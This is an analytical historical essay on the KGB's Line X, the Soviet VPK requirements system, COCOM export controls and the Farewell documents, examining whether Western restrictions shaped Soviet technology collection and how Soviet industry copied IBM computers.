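# KGB Line X and Soviet acquisition of controlled Western technology

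## The Soviet collection programme and how the West learned of it

From about 1970 the Soviet Union ran a centrally planned programme to obtain Western technology for its weapons and industry. Soviet organisations bought some of it, gathered some from published reports and conferences, and got the rest through spies and smugglers. One of the main collectors was Line X, which consisted of Directorate T officers posted abroad. Directorate T was the scientific and technical branch of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm. A few Western officials suspected during the 1970s that such a programme existed. They had no proof until 1981, when Vladimir Vetrov, a Directorate T officer, began passing the directorate's papers to French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell.

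Throughout that period the United States and its allies were trying to keep their most useful military technology out of Soviet hands. Cases in which access changed are better evidence of whether these restrictions influenced what Soviet collectors pursued than a count of stolen secrets. Western governments restricted a radar or a computer because it was useful in war, and Soviet weapon designers wanted it for the same reason, so the two sides' lists would overlap heavily even if the restrictions had no effect on collection. When Western governments stopped the sale of something the Soviet Union had been buying, its buyers might smuggle it, do without it, or build their own. When governments allowed the sale of a restricted item, covert collection of it should have fallen if the restriction had been driving it. Items that were never restricted are also a useful check, because spies who pursued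 them cannot have been responding to a ban. Whether restrictions influence what spies pursue is now also a question for the most capable AI models, some of which their developers or governments keep from general use.

### Why the Soviet Union wanted Western technology

The Soviet Union was weaker in production than in science. Gus Weiss handled technology transfer on the National Security Council staff in the 1970s and again under President Reagan. In *Duping the Soviets*, he granted that Soviet scientists had earned their reputation in pure research and had shown originality in rocketry. But he listed many failings in Soviet industry, including difficulty turning laboratory results into products, poor quality control, and hopeless cost accounting even in the defence sector. He put the Soviet lag in computers and microelectronics at more than a decade.

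The US Office of the Secretary of Defense reached much the same diagnosis in its 1985 white paper *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology*, which published figures from Vetrov's documents. It judged that the Soviet shortfall was in engineering, specifically in turning devices that were advanced by Western standards into military hardware that factories could mass-produce. The Soviet defence industries therefore requested mostly equipment.

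The economist Philip Hanson, in *The Soviet Union's acquisition of Western technology after Stalin*, traced the demand for Western machinery to factory directors rather than central planners, who generally dislike foreign trade because they cannot give orders to a foreign supplier. A Soviet factory director faced output targets that usually rose every year. His domestic suppliers delivered late, cared little about quality and took no responsibility for repairs or spare parts, whereas Western firms were bound by contracts and faced competition. Price did not deter him, because the plan provided the money for any machine it included. Requests for Western machinery therefore piled up, and the planners, who were cautious about foreign debt, rationed the convertible currency to pay for it.

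Because foreign currency was rationed, Soviet planners would have had a motive to copy Western machines even without an embargo. A ministry that bought one machine and copied it needed far less currency than one that bought a hundred. Weapon designers also needed to know about Western weapons because, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Soviet rules required them to compare every major project with the best Western equivalent before approval and again at later design stages.

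Détente, the easing of relations that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger pursued in the early 1970s, made it much easier for the Soviet Union to learn about Western technology. Kissinger hoped that trade would tie the Soviet economy to the world economy and steady the political relationship, while Soviet leaders hoped to get grain, credit and technology. The two governments set up joint commissions on subjects including agriculture, nuclear energy and computers, and from 1972 Soviet delegations toured American firms and laboratories.

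Intelligence officers travelled with Soviet delegations to the United States. Weiss recalled that in one agricultural delegation of about a hundred people, roughly a third were known or suspected intelligence officers, and that a Soviet guest at Boeing put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. A group of leading figures in the Soviet computer and electronics industry obtained visas to visit a small watch company on Long Island. Three days before arriving, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor firm to the itinerary, which left the Defense Department no time to object. In 1973 Soviet negotiators offered to buy fifty transport aircraft from Lockheed, then short of money, if the company would build and equip a complete aircraft-manufacturing complex in the Soviet Union. They made a similar proposal to Boeing and used the competition between the two firms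 to press them for technical data.

Weiss had spent a decade arguing that Washington underrated the problem, and he chose anecdotes that supported his case. Even so, a striking amount of what he described was lawful. He himself pointed out that the late change of itinerary broke no rule, and neither did the bargaining with Lockheed. Soviet collectors were already using whatever access they had before any prohibition applied.

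### COCOM and the three channels

The prohibitions came mainly from COCOM, the Coordinating Committee that the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to agree on what not to sell to communist states. By 1985 its members were Japan and the NATO countries other than Iceland and Spain. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) records that Spain and Australia joined later. The committee lasted until March 1994. Any member could veto another's application to export something that needed COCOM's approval.

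COCOM kept three lists of controlled goods. Firms in member countries were not allowed to export anything on the munitions list or the atomic list to the Soviet Union. The industrial list covered dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and the committee decided on these case by case. According to Hanson, Britain's edition of the industrial list filled 62 pages of small type in 1985, about two-thirds of them on electronics, computing and telecommunications, and delegates were reviewing around a hundred proposed deals a week. They published neither agendas nor minutes. The committee allowed some sales, including advanced machine tools for the Soviet car maker AvtoVAZ. Reviewers apparently judged that these tools were suited to little besides making cars.

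The West withheld technology to varying degrees. A classified missile design was entirely off limits, while a machine tool might need a licence that COCOM would grant to one customer and refuse to another. The United States also kept a national control list somewhat longer than COCOM's, so a European firm could sometimes lawfully sell what an American competitor could not. Neutral countries such as Austria and Finland were not members of COCOM, though most companies there and elsewhere in Europe preferred to avoid disputes with Washington. "Controlled technology" here means anything under a legal or official limit on transfer, whether through classification, embargo or a licence requirement.

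The Soviet Union acquired Western technology through three main channels, one of which was legal purchase. Before 1980, for instance, it bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, the raw material of integrated circuits, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. Export controls did not yet cover the silicon.

James Harper, an American electronics engineer, sold documents to Polish intelligence between 1971 and 1981. His future wife had access to missile-defence contracts at Systems Control, a California company, and through her he obtained dozens of documents on possible American defences against ballistic missiles. The Poles passed the material to Moscow.

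Diversion is the illegal shipment of controlled but unclassified goods to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. The best-known diverter was Richard Mueller, a West German trader who at one time ran more than 75 companies in six countries. The Office of the Secretary of Defense estimated that between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chip-making equipment worth at least several tens of millions of dollars. In late 1983 he bought seven large American VAX computers through dummy firms in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way to the Soviet Union.

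Men like Mueller were contractors, which made diversion hard for counterintelligence services to stop. They worked for a fee or commission, met their customers in Moscow or elsewhere beyond Western surveillance, and arranged the front companies, purchase, shipping and sometimes installation themselves. It made little difference to them whether a customer was a trade official or an intelligence officer. The manufacturer rarely knew about the diversion and was often deceived by false papers.

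Hanson sorts technology transfer into "negotiable" channels, which need a willing seller, and "non-negotiable" ones, such as espionage and copying, which do not. Diversion falls between the two, because the manufacturer sells willingly but is mistaken about who the customer is. Espionage tended to supply documents and single samples that engineers could study, while diversion tended to supply equipment in the quantities a production line needs. The Office of the Secretary of Defense described two Soviet programmes, apparently administered separately. The Military-Industrial Commission, or VPK, which ranked the defence industries' requests and assigned them to collectors, ran the programme for one-of-a-kind items and documents. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services ran the other, for bulk goods. The same Soviet officials sometimes worked for both.

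### Directorate T, Line X and the GRU

Soviet intelligence had collected foreign technology for decades before Directorate T existed, for example from German industry in the 1920s and the atomic bomb project in the 1940s. Sources disagree about when the directorate began. The Federation of American Scientists says the KGB created it in 1963 out of an earlier Department 10. Weiss dates it to 1970, when the Soviet government and the Communist Party's Central Committee set out to reinvigorate scientific collection. According to a note in Oleson, the KGB established a Tenth Department for this work in 1963 and raised it to a full directorate in 1970, with Line X as its operating arm. This account seems the most likely, and it would explain both dates. By 1972 Directorate T had several hundred officers at headquarters.

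The Office of the Secretary of Defense later put its strength at about 1,000 officers, of whom nearly 300 served abroad in Line X. Most had scientific training and had worked as scientists or engineers. They typically posed as embassy science attachés, staff of commercial sections and trade missions, officials of international organisations, or members of academic exchanges. A favourite cover was "acceptance engineer", an inspector whom a Soviet customer sent to a Western factory, often for a year or more, to check goods on order. The largest stations were probably in Bonn, Cologne, London, New York, Tokyo and Vienna. Paris had been among them until France expelled Soviet officials en masse in 1983.

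Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB officer in Tokyo in the late 1970s, recalled that 25 Line X officers there sent a ton of samples and documents to Moscow every two weeks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East* (1997). By 1975, Directorate T had at least 77 agents and 42 trusted contacts working in companies and laboratories in the United States, according to a count by the historian Derek Leebaert that Oleson quotes.

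Line X had a larger rival in the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, though popular accounts often treat Line X as the whole programme. Collecting technology was part of the job for all of the GRU's roughly 1,500 officers outside the Soviet Union, most of whom had technical backgrounds, and the GRU kept no separate corps of scientific specialists. These officers included all the Soviet military attachés, and others worked under cover at the airline Aeroflot and in the merchant fleet.

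In several key defence industries, the GRU probably satisfied more requirements (entries on the VPK's list of wanted items) than the KGB. The Americans estimated that it met ten times as many for communications equipment; five times as many for strategic missiles and space vehicles, and for projectiles and explosives; and twice as many for the nuclear and laser industry, and for radars and large computers. American officials attributed this lead to bolder methods, a wider choice of cover jobs and a clearer understanding of what the customers wanted. The record of Line X therefore covers only part of Soviet collection, though the KGB was not necessarily a minor collector overall, since the comparison includes only five of the twelve industries whose requests the VPK handled.

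Other organisations also collected technology. The State Committee for Science and Technology (GKNT) arranged scientific agreements and visits, and the Academy of Sciences sent its members to Western conferences and universities. The Ministry of Foreign Trade bought technology openly where possible and otherwise helped to divert it. East European services, especially those of East Germany, Poland and Hungary, worked for Moscow in return for economic concessions. Western targets tended to see them as less of a threat, and their officers faced lighter travel restrictions in the United States than Soviet officers did.

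This division of labour depended partly on how accessible the technology was. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) described the intelligence services as primarily responsible for acquiring classified, export-controlled and proprietary technology. These services and their East European partners also supplied about 90 percent of the material that Soviet officials rated as most significant. But they also collected plenty of unclassified material, and the trade ministry acquired technology both legally and illegally. The division of labour suggests a link between export controls and theft, but it is not enough to establish whether a particular ban caused a particular theft.

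### Vetrov and the Farewell documents

In the early 1970s American intelligence had no standing instruction to look for a Soviet programme to collect technology, and few if any sources who could have reported on one. Weiss and a handful of colleagues pieced together evidence from the behaviour of the delegations and a few intercepted shipments. In one case officials replaced an embargoed computer with sandbags and sent the container on. When they asked for help, they were usually told there was no evidence of a grand design. Under President Carter the CIA began to report that Western computers were ending up in the Soviet defence industry, and it assigned staff to the subject, but nobody in Washington had yet seen the Soviet plan.

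Vetrov was an engineer who had served in Paris from 1965 to 1970. There he befriended Jacques Prévost, a senior employee of the electronics firm Thomson-CSF with ties to the DST, France's domestic counterintelligence service. When Vetrov crashed his car after drinking, Prévost helped him hide the accident from his superiors. After a later posting to Canada ended early, Vetrov returned to Moscow and a desk job in Directorate T, where he evaluated what Line X collected. According to AASSDN's *Affaire Farewell* (2021), an account from an association of French intelligence veterans, he also prepared files for the senior officials who approved new collection, so papers that the KGB normally kept in separate compartments were together in his office for a few days at a time.

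Vetrov had mixed motives. He had seen French living standards and compared them with Soviet ones, and his chiefs had ignored a report he wrote proposing improvements to his service. Around the turn of 1981 he contacted Prévost and volunteered to work for the DST, which was not equipped to run a source in Moscow. He chose the DST because he believed the KGB had penetrated France's foreign intelligence service. The DST improvised, using as go-betweens first a Thomson-CSF representative in Moscow, then a French military attaché and his wife, who swapped shopping baskets with Vetrov in a market. The CIA supplied a miniature camera.

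From the spring of 1981 to early 1982, Vetrov handed over Directorate T's reports on its goals, successes and unmet requests, along with papers of the VPK. He named more than 200 Line X officers. He generally did not know which Westerners worked for them and could offer only clues. In July 1981, at the economic summit in Ottawa, President Mitterrand told President Reagan about the source in a private meeting. Mitterrand had just alarmed the Americans by bringing communist ministers into his government, and the news did much to restore confidence between the two countries. The CIA then received the documents.

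Vetrov stopped coming to meetings after February 1982. He had stabbed his mistress in a parked car and killed a man who came upon them, and a court sent him to prison for the attack. The French learned of this only in the autumn, from the Americans. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the stabbing to November 1982, but the missed meetings fit an earlier date, and Weiss places it around January. The KGB seems to have discovered his treason in 1983, while Vetrov was in prison.

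Weiss and several others say that Soviet authorities executed Vetrov in 1983. The French national library's record, *Vladimir Ippolitovitch Vetrov (1932-1985)*, gives his date of death as 23 January 1985. The later date is better because it specifies the day, which the accounts that favour 1983 do not, and because it leaves time for an investigation and a second trial after the KGB discovered his spying.

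Counts of what he delivered also differ. CF2R's sceptical French assessment, *La véritable portée de l'affaire Farewell* (2009), gives nearly 3,000 documents, and the precise-looking figure of 2,997 that sometimes circulates belongs with this lower count. Weiss gives 4,000 documents and AASSDN nearly 4,000, but Oleson writes of some 4,000 pages and The Independent of more than 3,000 pages. Authors have evidently confused pages with documents. We can safely say only "three to four thousand", and the difference does not affect the argument.

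### How far to trust the evidence

The first doubt about the papers was whether they were genuine. DST leaders long feared that the KGB was feeding them false information, while Mitterrand later came to suspect that the CIA had planted Vetrov to test whether France would share what it got. Neither theory is very convincing. It is hard to think of a deception valuable enough for the KGB to give away its own technology officers across the West, and KGB veterans who met their former opponents after the Cold War conceded that the French had achieved a real coup.

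How much the papers added to existing knowledge is more open to argument. In his CF2R assessment, Eric Denécé held that the West had known the aims of Soviet technical espionage since Oleg Penkovsky's disclosures in 1961, and that Vetrov added useful detail. Weiss described reading the documents as seeing his worst nightmares come true. These views are easier to reconcile if, according to AASSDN, Western governments were surprised less by the extent of the looting than by the planning behind it, in which industries reported their gaps each year and the VPK sent collectors to fill them. The industries' requests are the valuable evidence on whether collection followed what the West withheld, because they record what Soviet officials wanted and not merely what they obtained.

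Their claims of success deserve more suspicion. The VPK's annual reports relied on evaluations by the ministries that had requested the material, which had little incentive to admit that it was useless. The collectors also had reasons to exaggerate. KGB defectors remembered Line X officials claiming that their haul was sometimes worth more than the KGB's entire annual budget. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate savings, yet it judged the published totals conservative, partly because the Soviet figures probably omitted capital costs and counted multi-year benefits only once. This reasoning concerns how the savings were calculated, so it does not make the totals reliable if the ministries inflated the underlying figures.

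The Reagan administration wrote the 1985 white paper to make the case for tighter export controls and stronger counterintelligence. Its officials chose which totals and examples to print and did not release the underlying documents. Kenneth DeGraffenreid, who directed intelligence programmes on the National Security Council staff, recalled that the FBI thought its colleagues were overstating the losses. Hanson provides at least a partial outside check because he saw some of the Soviet files in the mid-1980s, though only those that officials gave him.

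The Farewell documents also have gaps. They contain nothing on the acquisition of equipment and technology for strategic nuclear submarines, although the Soviet Union was almost certainly interested in them. Vetrov may not have had access to those files, or another service may have handled the work, so an item's absence from the documents is weak evidence that nobody was collecting it. The published figures come mostly from the late 1970s and early 1980s. They cover those few years in detail but reveal little about Soviet collection before the West tightened or relaxed its controls earlier in the 1970s.

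Some parts of the record are therefore much more reliable than others. The requirements are the most reliable, because Soviet officials wrote them for internal use before anyone had collected anything, and had little reason to ask for things they did not want. Each came with a priority and a budget, and often the name of a Western company. Reports that a collector had obtained a particular item come next, especially where a Western court case or customs seizure matches them. The estimates of rubles saved and years gained are the least reliable, though people quote them most.

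## How requests were set and how much of the take was controlled

### From the design bureau to the annual report

Soviet engineers, rather than spies, decided what Western technology to ask for. They worked in the research institutes and design bureaus that developed weapons, and closely followed Western scientific and industrial publications. Most of what they read was open literature, supplemented by intercepted communications and other intelligence. When engineers found a device or method that could help a project, their ministry requested it. A technical centre under the GKNT gathered requests from the twelve industries and proposed priorities, and the VPK made the final decisions.

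According to the CIA's *Soviet Requirements for Western Technology* (1988), the VPK weighed how badly a particular weapon programme needed an item and how many other programmes could use it. A component useful to a single missile could rank high if Soviet planners considered that missile essential, and so could a general-purpose instrument that would help dozens of projects a little.

The Office of the Secretary of Defense published a few entries from the list. In one, from the late 1970s, the ministries for aviation, communications equipment and electronics jointly asked for components and programming devices for the digital memory of a cruise-missile computer. The Soviet Union was developing long-range cruise missiles, which needed large memories to navigate, and its industry had trouble making reliable ones. The VPK gave the request its top code, A-1, because the ministries needed the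 technology to solve a problem in producing a future weapon. The entry specified both samples and documents, a spending limit of 170,000 rubles and the KGB as the collector.

In the early 1980s the electronics ministry asked for a Fairchild/Xincom tester, an American machine that checked whether memory chips worked. It wanted one to copy and more for its production lines. The request's code, B-1, meant that the item would substantially cut the time and cost of producing new weapons. The VPK allowed up to 4.5 million rubles and assigned the request jointly to the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the KGB. The collectors obtained a tester, and Soviet engineers copied its design, which reportedly saved them several hundred man-years of work. They could also use the original to help copy Western chips.

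Some entries were very exact. One, for documents on the IBM 370 computer, listed the models by number and specified operating-system data no older than 1974. A few named a person who had the item.

After approving the list, the VPK divided it among the KGB, the GRU, at least four other Soviet agencies and the East European services. Soviet officials regarded all this collection as intelligence work, even when the collector was a trade official or a member of the Academy of Sciences. Everything they collected went to the technical centre, which logged it, passed it to the ministries and checked that their institutes were using it. The institutes reported back every month.

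The VPK's annual report gave the number of documents and samples obtained, the rubles saved, and the number and priority of the requests collectors had satisfied. Copies went to the head of the Soviet government, the Central Committee and the headquarters of the collecting agencies. The VPK revised its list of requests about once a year and was still directing the choice of targets after 1990, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology*.

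The evaluators most valued material that changed the direction of an existing project, which happened in about a hundred projects a year. They ranked material that prompted new research second, with several hundred cases. Far more often, in several thousand projects a year, Western technology raised the technical level of work that Soviet engineers were already doing. In more than a thousand projects, it let them shorten or skip a stage.

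### What the VPK was willing to pay

The published budgets varied widely. These are the maximum sums that the VPK set aside for some of the items it wanted:

| Item | What the VPK wanted | Budget in rubles |
|---|---|---|
| Fairchild/Xincom memory tester | Sample and documents | 4,500,000 |
| American MK 46 torpedo | Hardware | More than 1,250,000 |
| American missile-defence concepts | Research documents | More than 200,000 |
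| Cruise-missile computer memory | Samples and documents | 170,000 |
| Control system of the US space shuttle | Documents | More than 50,000 |
| High-energy lasers | Documents | More than 50,000 |
| Radio from the U-2 spy plane | Hardware | More than 50,000 |
| Excimer laser | Dual-use product | More than 20,000 |

These sums do not measure how closely the West guarded each item. The largest budget, for a commercial testing machine, was 26 times that of the cruise-missile memory, although the memory had the higher priority. The tester's budget may also have covered several machines. Large industrial equipment was expensive however a buyer obtained it, whereas the price of a secret document was whatever its seller would accept.

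The VPK had about half a billion rubles a year for roughly 3,500 requirements, or about 143,000 rubles each, so the cruise-missile request was close to average.

The dollar value of the fund is less certain. The Office of the Secretary of Defense converted it to about $1.4 billion in 1980 purchasing power. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* gives the official American exchange rate for that year as $1.47 to the ruble, which makes the fund worth about $735 million. *Pentagon Sheds Light on How West's Technology Ends Up in Soviet Weapons*, a 1985 press report, quotes a congressional source who warned that the true dollar value might be much lower than the official estimate.

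That press report described the half-billion rubles as an annual saving, when it was a purchasing budget. Soviet ministries claimed to have saved 1.4 billion rubles in research costs over 1976–80. Over the same five years the VPK would have reserved about 2.5 billion. It may have spent less, because collectors failed to fill most requests in any given year. The recorded savings also covered only part of what they brought back. Still, the published totals do not establish that the programme paid for itself.

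### Lawful means first

The GKNT oversaw the foreign currency that the Soviet Union spent on legal purchases of uncontrolled Western technology for military use. The CIA reported in 1982 that when the GKNT could not get an item openly or legally, it tasked Soviet intelligence with acquiring it covertly. These orders went through the VPK.

This is the most direct evidence that closing off access redirected Soviet collection, but it concerns who collected an item much more than which items were sought. By the time the GKNT failed to buy an item, an engineer had already asked for it. An embargo could therefore lead the Soviets to steal something they would otherwise have bought, without increasing their demand for it.

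Soviet industry, for example, had trouble producing computer memories for Moscow's missile-defence system, and Soviet trade organisations had a high-priority request for Western equipment that would help. COCOM had embargoed this equipment, so they picked out a firm in California and had the equipment shipped illegally through the Far East and Western Europe. The CIA thought Soviet engineers could probably have solved the problem themselves, given more time and resources.

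The Soviet Union sometimes responded to a ban by buying from another country. It ordered oceanographic survey ships from foreign yards and wanted American equipment for them. When the United States embargoed the equipment, the ships were fitted with West European equivalents. Buying from a second supplier, where one existed, was cheaper and safer than smuggling.

The GKNT could also fail to get an item because the manufacturer refused to sell a proprietary design at any price, or because the planners might not release the currency. Controlled goods could sometimes be sold lawfully, since COCOM could approve exports of dual-use goods. Hanson estimated that such approved goods made up about 4 percent of American exports to the Soviet Union in the late 1970s. The share was low partly because so much of that trade was in farm products, and he expected the European figure to be higher.

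When Soviet officials knew that a technology was restricted, they sometimes chose who would collect it before anyone had tried to buy it lawfully. They assigned the Xincom tester to the trade ministry and the KGB from the start. They regarded American and allied defence contractors as difficult targets because of company and government security rules, and gave them mainly to the intelligence services.

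Intelligence officers also collected openly available material. The VPK named at least 35 scientific conferences as sources in the late 1970s, on subjects such as radar, lasers and chemical engineering. The GRU covered the International Radar Conference, and the KGB covered a conference on integrated optics. Soviet evaluators rated some of this material among the most significant they received for military projects, and credited the most useful conferences with saving about 100 man-years of research. KGB officers also supervised the lawful collection that the GKNT carried out abroad.

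### How many requests the collectors met

In the early 1980s the VPK issued more than 3,500 requirements a year, and the list was growing by about 15 percent annually. The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that collectors fully or partly met about a third of the requirements each year and kept trying to meet the rest.

Other sources give higher success rates. The National Academies reported that collectors fully satisfied more than 3,500 requirements between 1976 and 1980, and described this as half of the total. Weiss credited Line X with meeting two-thirds to three-quarters of its requirements.

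These rates are partly compatible, because unmet requests stayed on the list. If collectors had met a third of all open requests each year and carried over the rest, they would have met 56 percent of any one year's new requests within two years and 70 percent within three. The real pattern must have been less regular, since collectors would have met the easy requests first and struggled with the others. But a yearly rate of a third could easily add up to something like Weiss's figure over time. His estimate also covered only Line X, and other collectors may have done better or worse.

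The National Academies' figure of a half is harder to explain. If the list stood at 3,500 in 1981 after growing by 15 percent a year, the five annual lists for 1976–80 would have contained about 11,700 entries, counting a request again each time it reappeared. Fully satisfying 3,500 of those is a success rate of about 30 percent, close to the Pentagon's third. The rate reaches a half only if each request is counted once and there were about 7,000 of them. The panel may also have misread its source. The Office of the Secretary of Defense gave a half as the share of satisfied requirements that came from the electronics and communications industries. The safest estimate is that a third of requests were satisfied each year.

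Carried-over requests also make the growth of the list less impressive. With two-thirds of its entries unmet each year, the list could lengthen for some time merely because old requests piled up. American officials took the growth as a sign that Soviet industry still relied on the West and that successful collection had raised its expectations, both of which may be true.

American officials also took the low success rate as strong evidence that Western security and export controls were working. But some requests must have failed for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong address or an agent who lost his job. The white paper did not say how many of the unmet requests were for items the West controlled. That breakdown would have been more useful than any of the published totals, because readers could have seen how often Soviet engineers asked for restricted items, including those they never received.

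Collectors acquired about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year. Soviet military researchers used about half of the hardware but only a fifth of the documents. The Soviet and East European intelligence services accounted for 60 to 70 percent of the requirements that collectors met in full, the GKNT and other scientific organisations for about 20 percent, and the Ministry of Foreign Trade for about 15 percent. These shares overlap somewhat because several agencies could contribute to one requirement.

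### The controlled share

Soviet evaluators judged 5 to 10 percent of the satisfied requirements to be the most significant for military research. For 1976–80, that is between 175 and 350 requirements. About 60 percent of this material was of American origin, though collectors did not necessarily obtain it in the United States.

About 70 percent of the most significant documents and hardware were probably under some form of Western government control. The scanned text of one online copy of the white paper gives 76 percent, apparently because of a scanning error. The clearer copy in *Letter to (Sanitized) from Robert M. Gates* (1985), which the CIA's deputy director for intelligence sent out on the day of publication, gives 70, as does the National Academies' account.

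Most of the documents that reached Moscow were not secret. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, a French official who studied Vetrov's papers found it absurd that Soviet spies got their information largely from open sources. The US Office of the Secretary of Defense also estimated that about 90 percent of the documents were unclassified, and that 10 to 20 percent of these were subject to other restrictions.

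Of 100,000 documents a year, about 10,000 were classified, and 9,000 to 18,000 of the remaining 90,000 had some other restriction. Controlled documents therefore made up roughly 19 to 28 percent of the total. Among the most significant acquisitions, the controlled share was 70 percent, or roughly 2.5 to 3.7 times as high.

The 70 percent figure for the most significant acquisitions includes hardware, whereas the 19 to 28 percent figure covers only documents. This difference probably does not explain the gap. In the late 1970s collectors obtained about 700 embargoed dual-use products a year, or 7 to 12 percent of the hardware. The true controlled share of hardware was higher, because this count leaves out weapons and other purely military equipment. But even if the West had controlled every piece of hardware, adding up to 10,000 pieces to 100,000 documents would raise the controlled share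 of the whole haul to no more than about 35 percent, half the share among the most significant acquisitions.

The definitions also differ. The restrictions on unclassified documents included companies' own rules on proprietary information, while the 70 percent figure covers only government controls. A consistent definition would lower the overall share and widen the gap.

A more serious problem is that the two percentages may count different units. Collectors gathered more than 400,000 documents in 1976–80 and fully satisfied about 3,500 requirements, an average of over a hundred documents per requirement. American analysts may have counted a whole batch as controlled if anything in it was. In that case the share would be high even if control had nothing to do with significance. For example, if 19 percent of all documents were controlled, a random batch of ten would have an 88 percent chance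 of containing at least one controlled document. The distortion would be smaller in real batches, because papers from one source tend to have the same status. But it could account for much of the gap, so the ratio of 2.5 to 3.7 is best treated as rough.

Controlled material was probably more valuable to Soviet weapon designers, on average, than uncontrolled material, though nobody can say by how much. The intelligence services, which did most of the collecting against guarded targets, supplied a much larger share of the most significant material than of everything collected. The GKNT and the other overt scientific collectors accounted for about 20 percent of satisfied requirements but only about 5 percent of the most significant acquisitions. Senior Western intelligence officials told the National Academies panel that espionage was the most valuable channel for Soviet military power, followed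 by diversion and then by uncontrolled technology.

### Whether controls created the demand

Controls may have raised Soviet demand, either by cutting off lawful supplies or by showing that an item was worth having. Alternatively, an item's military value may have led to both the controls and the requests. The high share of the best material that was controlled fits both explanations equally well.

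The way the VPK ranked requests favours the common-cause explanation. It considered how much a particular weapon needed the item and how widely the item could be used, and neither measure depended on whether the West restricted it. Engineers working on a cruise missile, for example, needed a reliable memory whether or not the United States would license one for export. The codes on the published entries also described what the technology would do for Soviet production.

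In 1988 the CIA tried to predict future Soviet requests by imitating this process. Its researchers asked the CIA analyst responsible for each type of Soviet weapon which systems would enter prototype testing between 1987 and 1990. For each system, the analyst identified the performance it would need, then the subsystems, components and technologies that would provide it, and rated the importance of each component and technology. The researchers then scored each technology out of 45. The score rose with the number of uses the technology had, though each further use added less than the one before. They could compare the most important technologies with what Soviet industry was already able to make, and treat any shortfall as a likely target for collection.

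The calculation left out export controls. The researchers believed their method simulated Soviet decisions adequately, which suggests they saw military need as enough to explain most requests. Their confidence rested largely on American analysts standing in for Soviet designers, so it is only moderate evidence about the actual designers. The emphasis on shortfalls also fits some industries badly. Soviet armour was already at least as good as Western armour, yet the armour and electro-optics industry claimed the largest savings of any industry from Western technology.

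Soviet demand also influenced Western controls. The CIA developed its method to help export-control officials anticipate what the Soviet Union would want. The Office of the Secretary of Defense recommended using the pattern of VPK requests to decide which technologies were militarily critical, and by 1985 COCOM had added selected items to its list to keep them from Soviet industry. Such controls would closely match Soviet requests even if the controls had no effect on the requests. This cannot explain much of the overlap in the late 1970s, when Western governments had not yet seen the VPK's list, but it becomes more important after 1981.

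The division of work between the Soviet programmes also inflated the controlled share. Engineers had less need of the VPK for things that trade organisations could buy openly. The Kama truck plant, for instance, received more than $1.5 billion worth of American and West European equipment through lawful trade over about seven years, according to the CIA, and later produced trucks for the Soviet army. Controlled technology therefore made up a larger share of the VPK's acquisitions than of everything the Soviet Union wanted from the West.

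Soviet demand for open, unrestricted material was also strong and growing. Between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, the number of American universities named in Soviet collection directives rose from about 20 to more than 60. Soviet industry mostly wanted their applied technology and engineering work, on subjects such as high-strength alloys and aerodynamics, and comparatively little of their basic research. The Soviet aerospace industries also made heavy use of unclassified NASA papers.

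Military need therefore explains Soviet engineers' requests better than restrictions do. Restrictions had a clearer influence on who acquired the technology and how.

### After controls tightened

Western governments tightened their controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, which offers a partial test of whether restrictions strongly increased demand. If they did, the controlled share of Soviet acquisitions should have risen. But that share should have risen somewhat even if Soviet collectors changed nothing, because the tighter controls would have covered some items they were already pursuing.

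The National Academies panel reported that the controlled share was apparently about 70 percent in 1981–85, much the same as in 1976–80. The panel applied this figure to everything collectors acquired, which cannot be right if at least 72 percent of the documents were unrestricted. The figure must refer to the most significant acquisitions, as it does in the white paper.

One would expect a steady share if the items Soviet designers valued most were already controlled before 1980 and the new restrictions mainly affected less important ones. This would support the common-cause explanation. But the share could also have stayed steady because newly controlled items raised it while better enforcement lowered it by a similar amount, by keeping some controlled items out of Soviet hands. The figure covers only successful acquisitions, so it is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

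The average number of requirements that collectors satisfied each year rose by about half in the early 1980s. If the number of most significant acquisitions rose in proportion, the steady share means that collectors were getting about 50 percent more controlled items than before, despite the tighter rules. They had also adapted to the embargo that followed the invasion of Afghanistan by relying more on the East European services.

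The period covered after the controls tightened may be shorter than the panel's dates imply. The white paper gave one combined figure for 1976–80 and the next five-year plan "so far". If that figure came from Vetrov's papers, which end in early 1982, it covers little more than a year of the new plan. During that time, collectors would still have been working through many requests that the VPK had approved under the looser controls.

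## Computers: IBM mainframes copied, supercomputers never obtained

The VPK's totals do not show whether restrictions came before or after requests. Computers are a better test because records show when the Soviets decided to copy IBM and when the United States issued its directive on computer exports.

### Why the Soviet bloc chose IBM

Soviet engineers built the first stored-program electronic computer in continental Europe, which began working in 1951, and in 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to put a computer into serial production. But Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, described the American lead as overwhelming by the mid-1960s. IBM built more than 14,000 computers of a single series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories took about 15 years to make perhaps 3,000 of the M-20 and its transistorised successor, the M-220.

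More than thirty Soviet plants made computers or computer parts, and equipment and programs for one model often did not work with another. IBM's System/360, announced in 1964, was a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs. By 1970 IBM had built more than 35,000 of them. Soviet engineers had also tried to produce a family of mutually compatible computers, the Ural-10 series, but it handled data processing poorly, and Soviet plants probably made fewer than a thousand.

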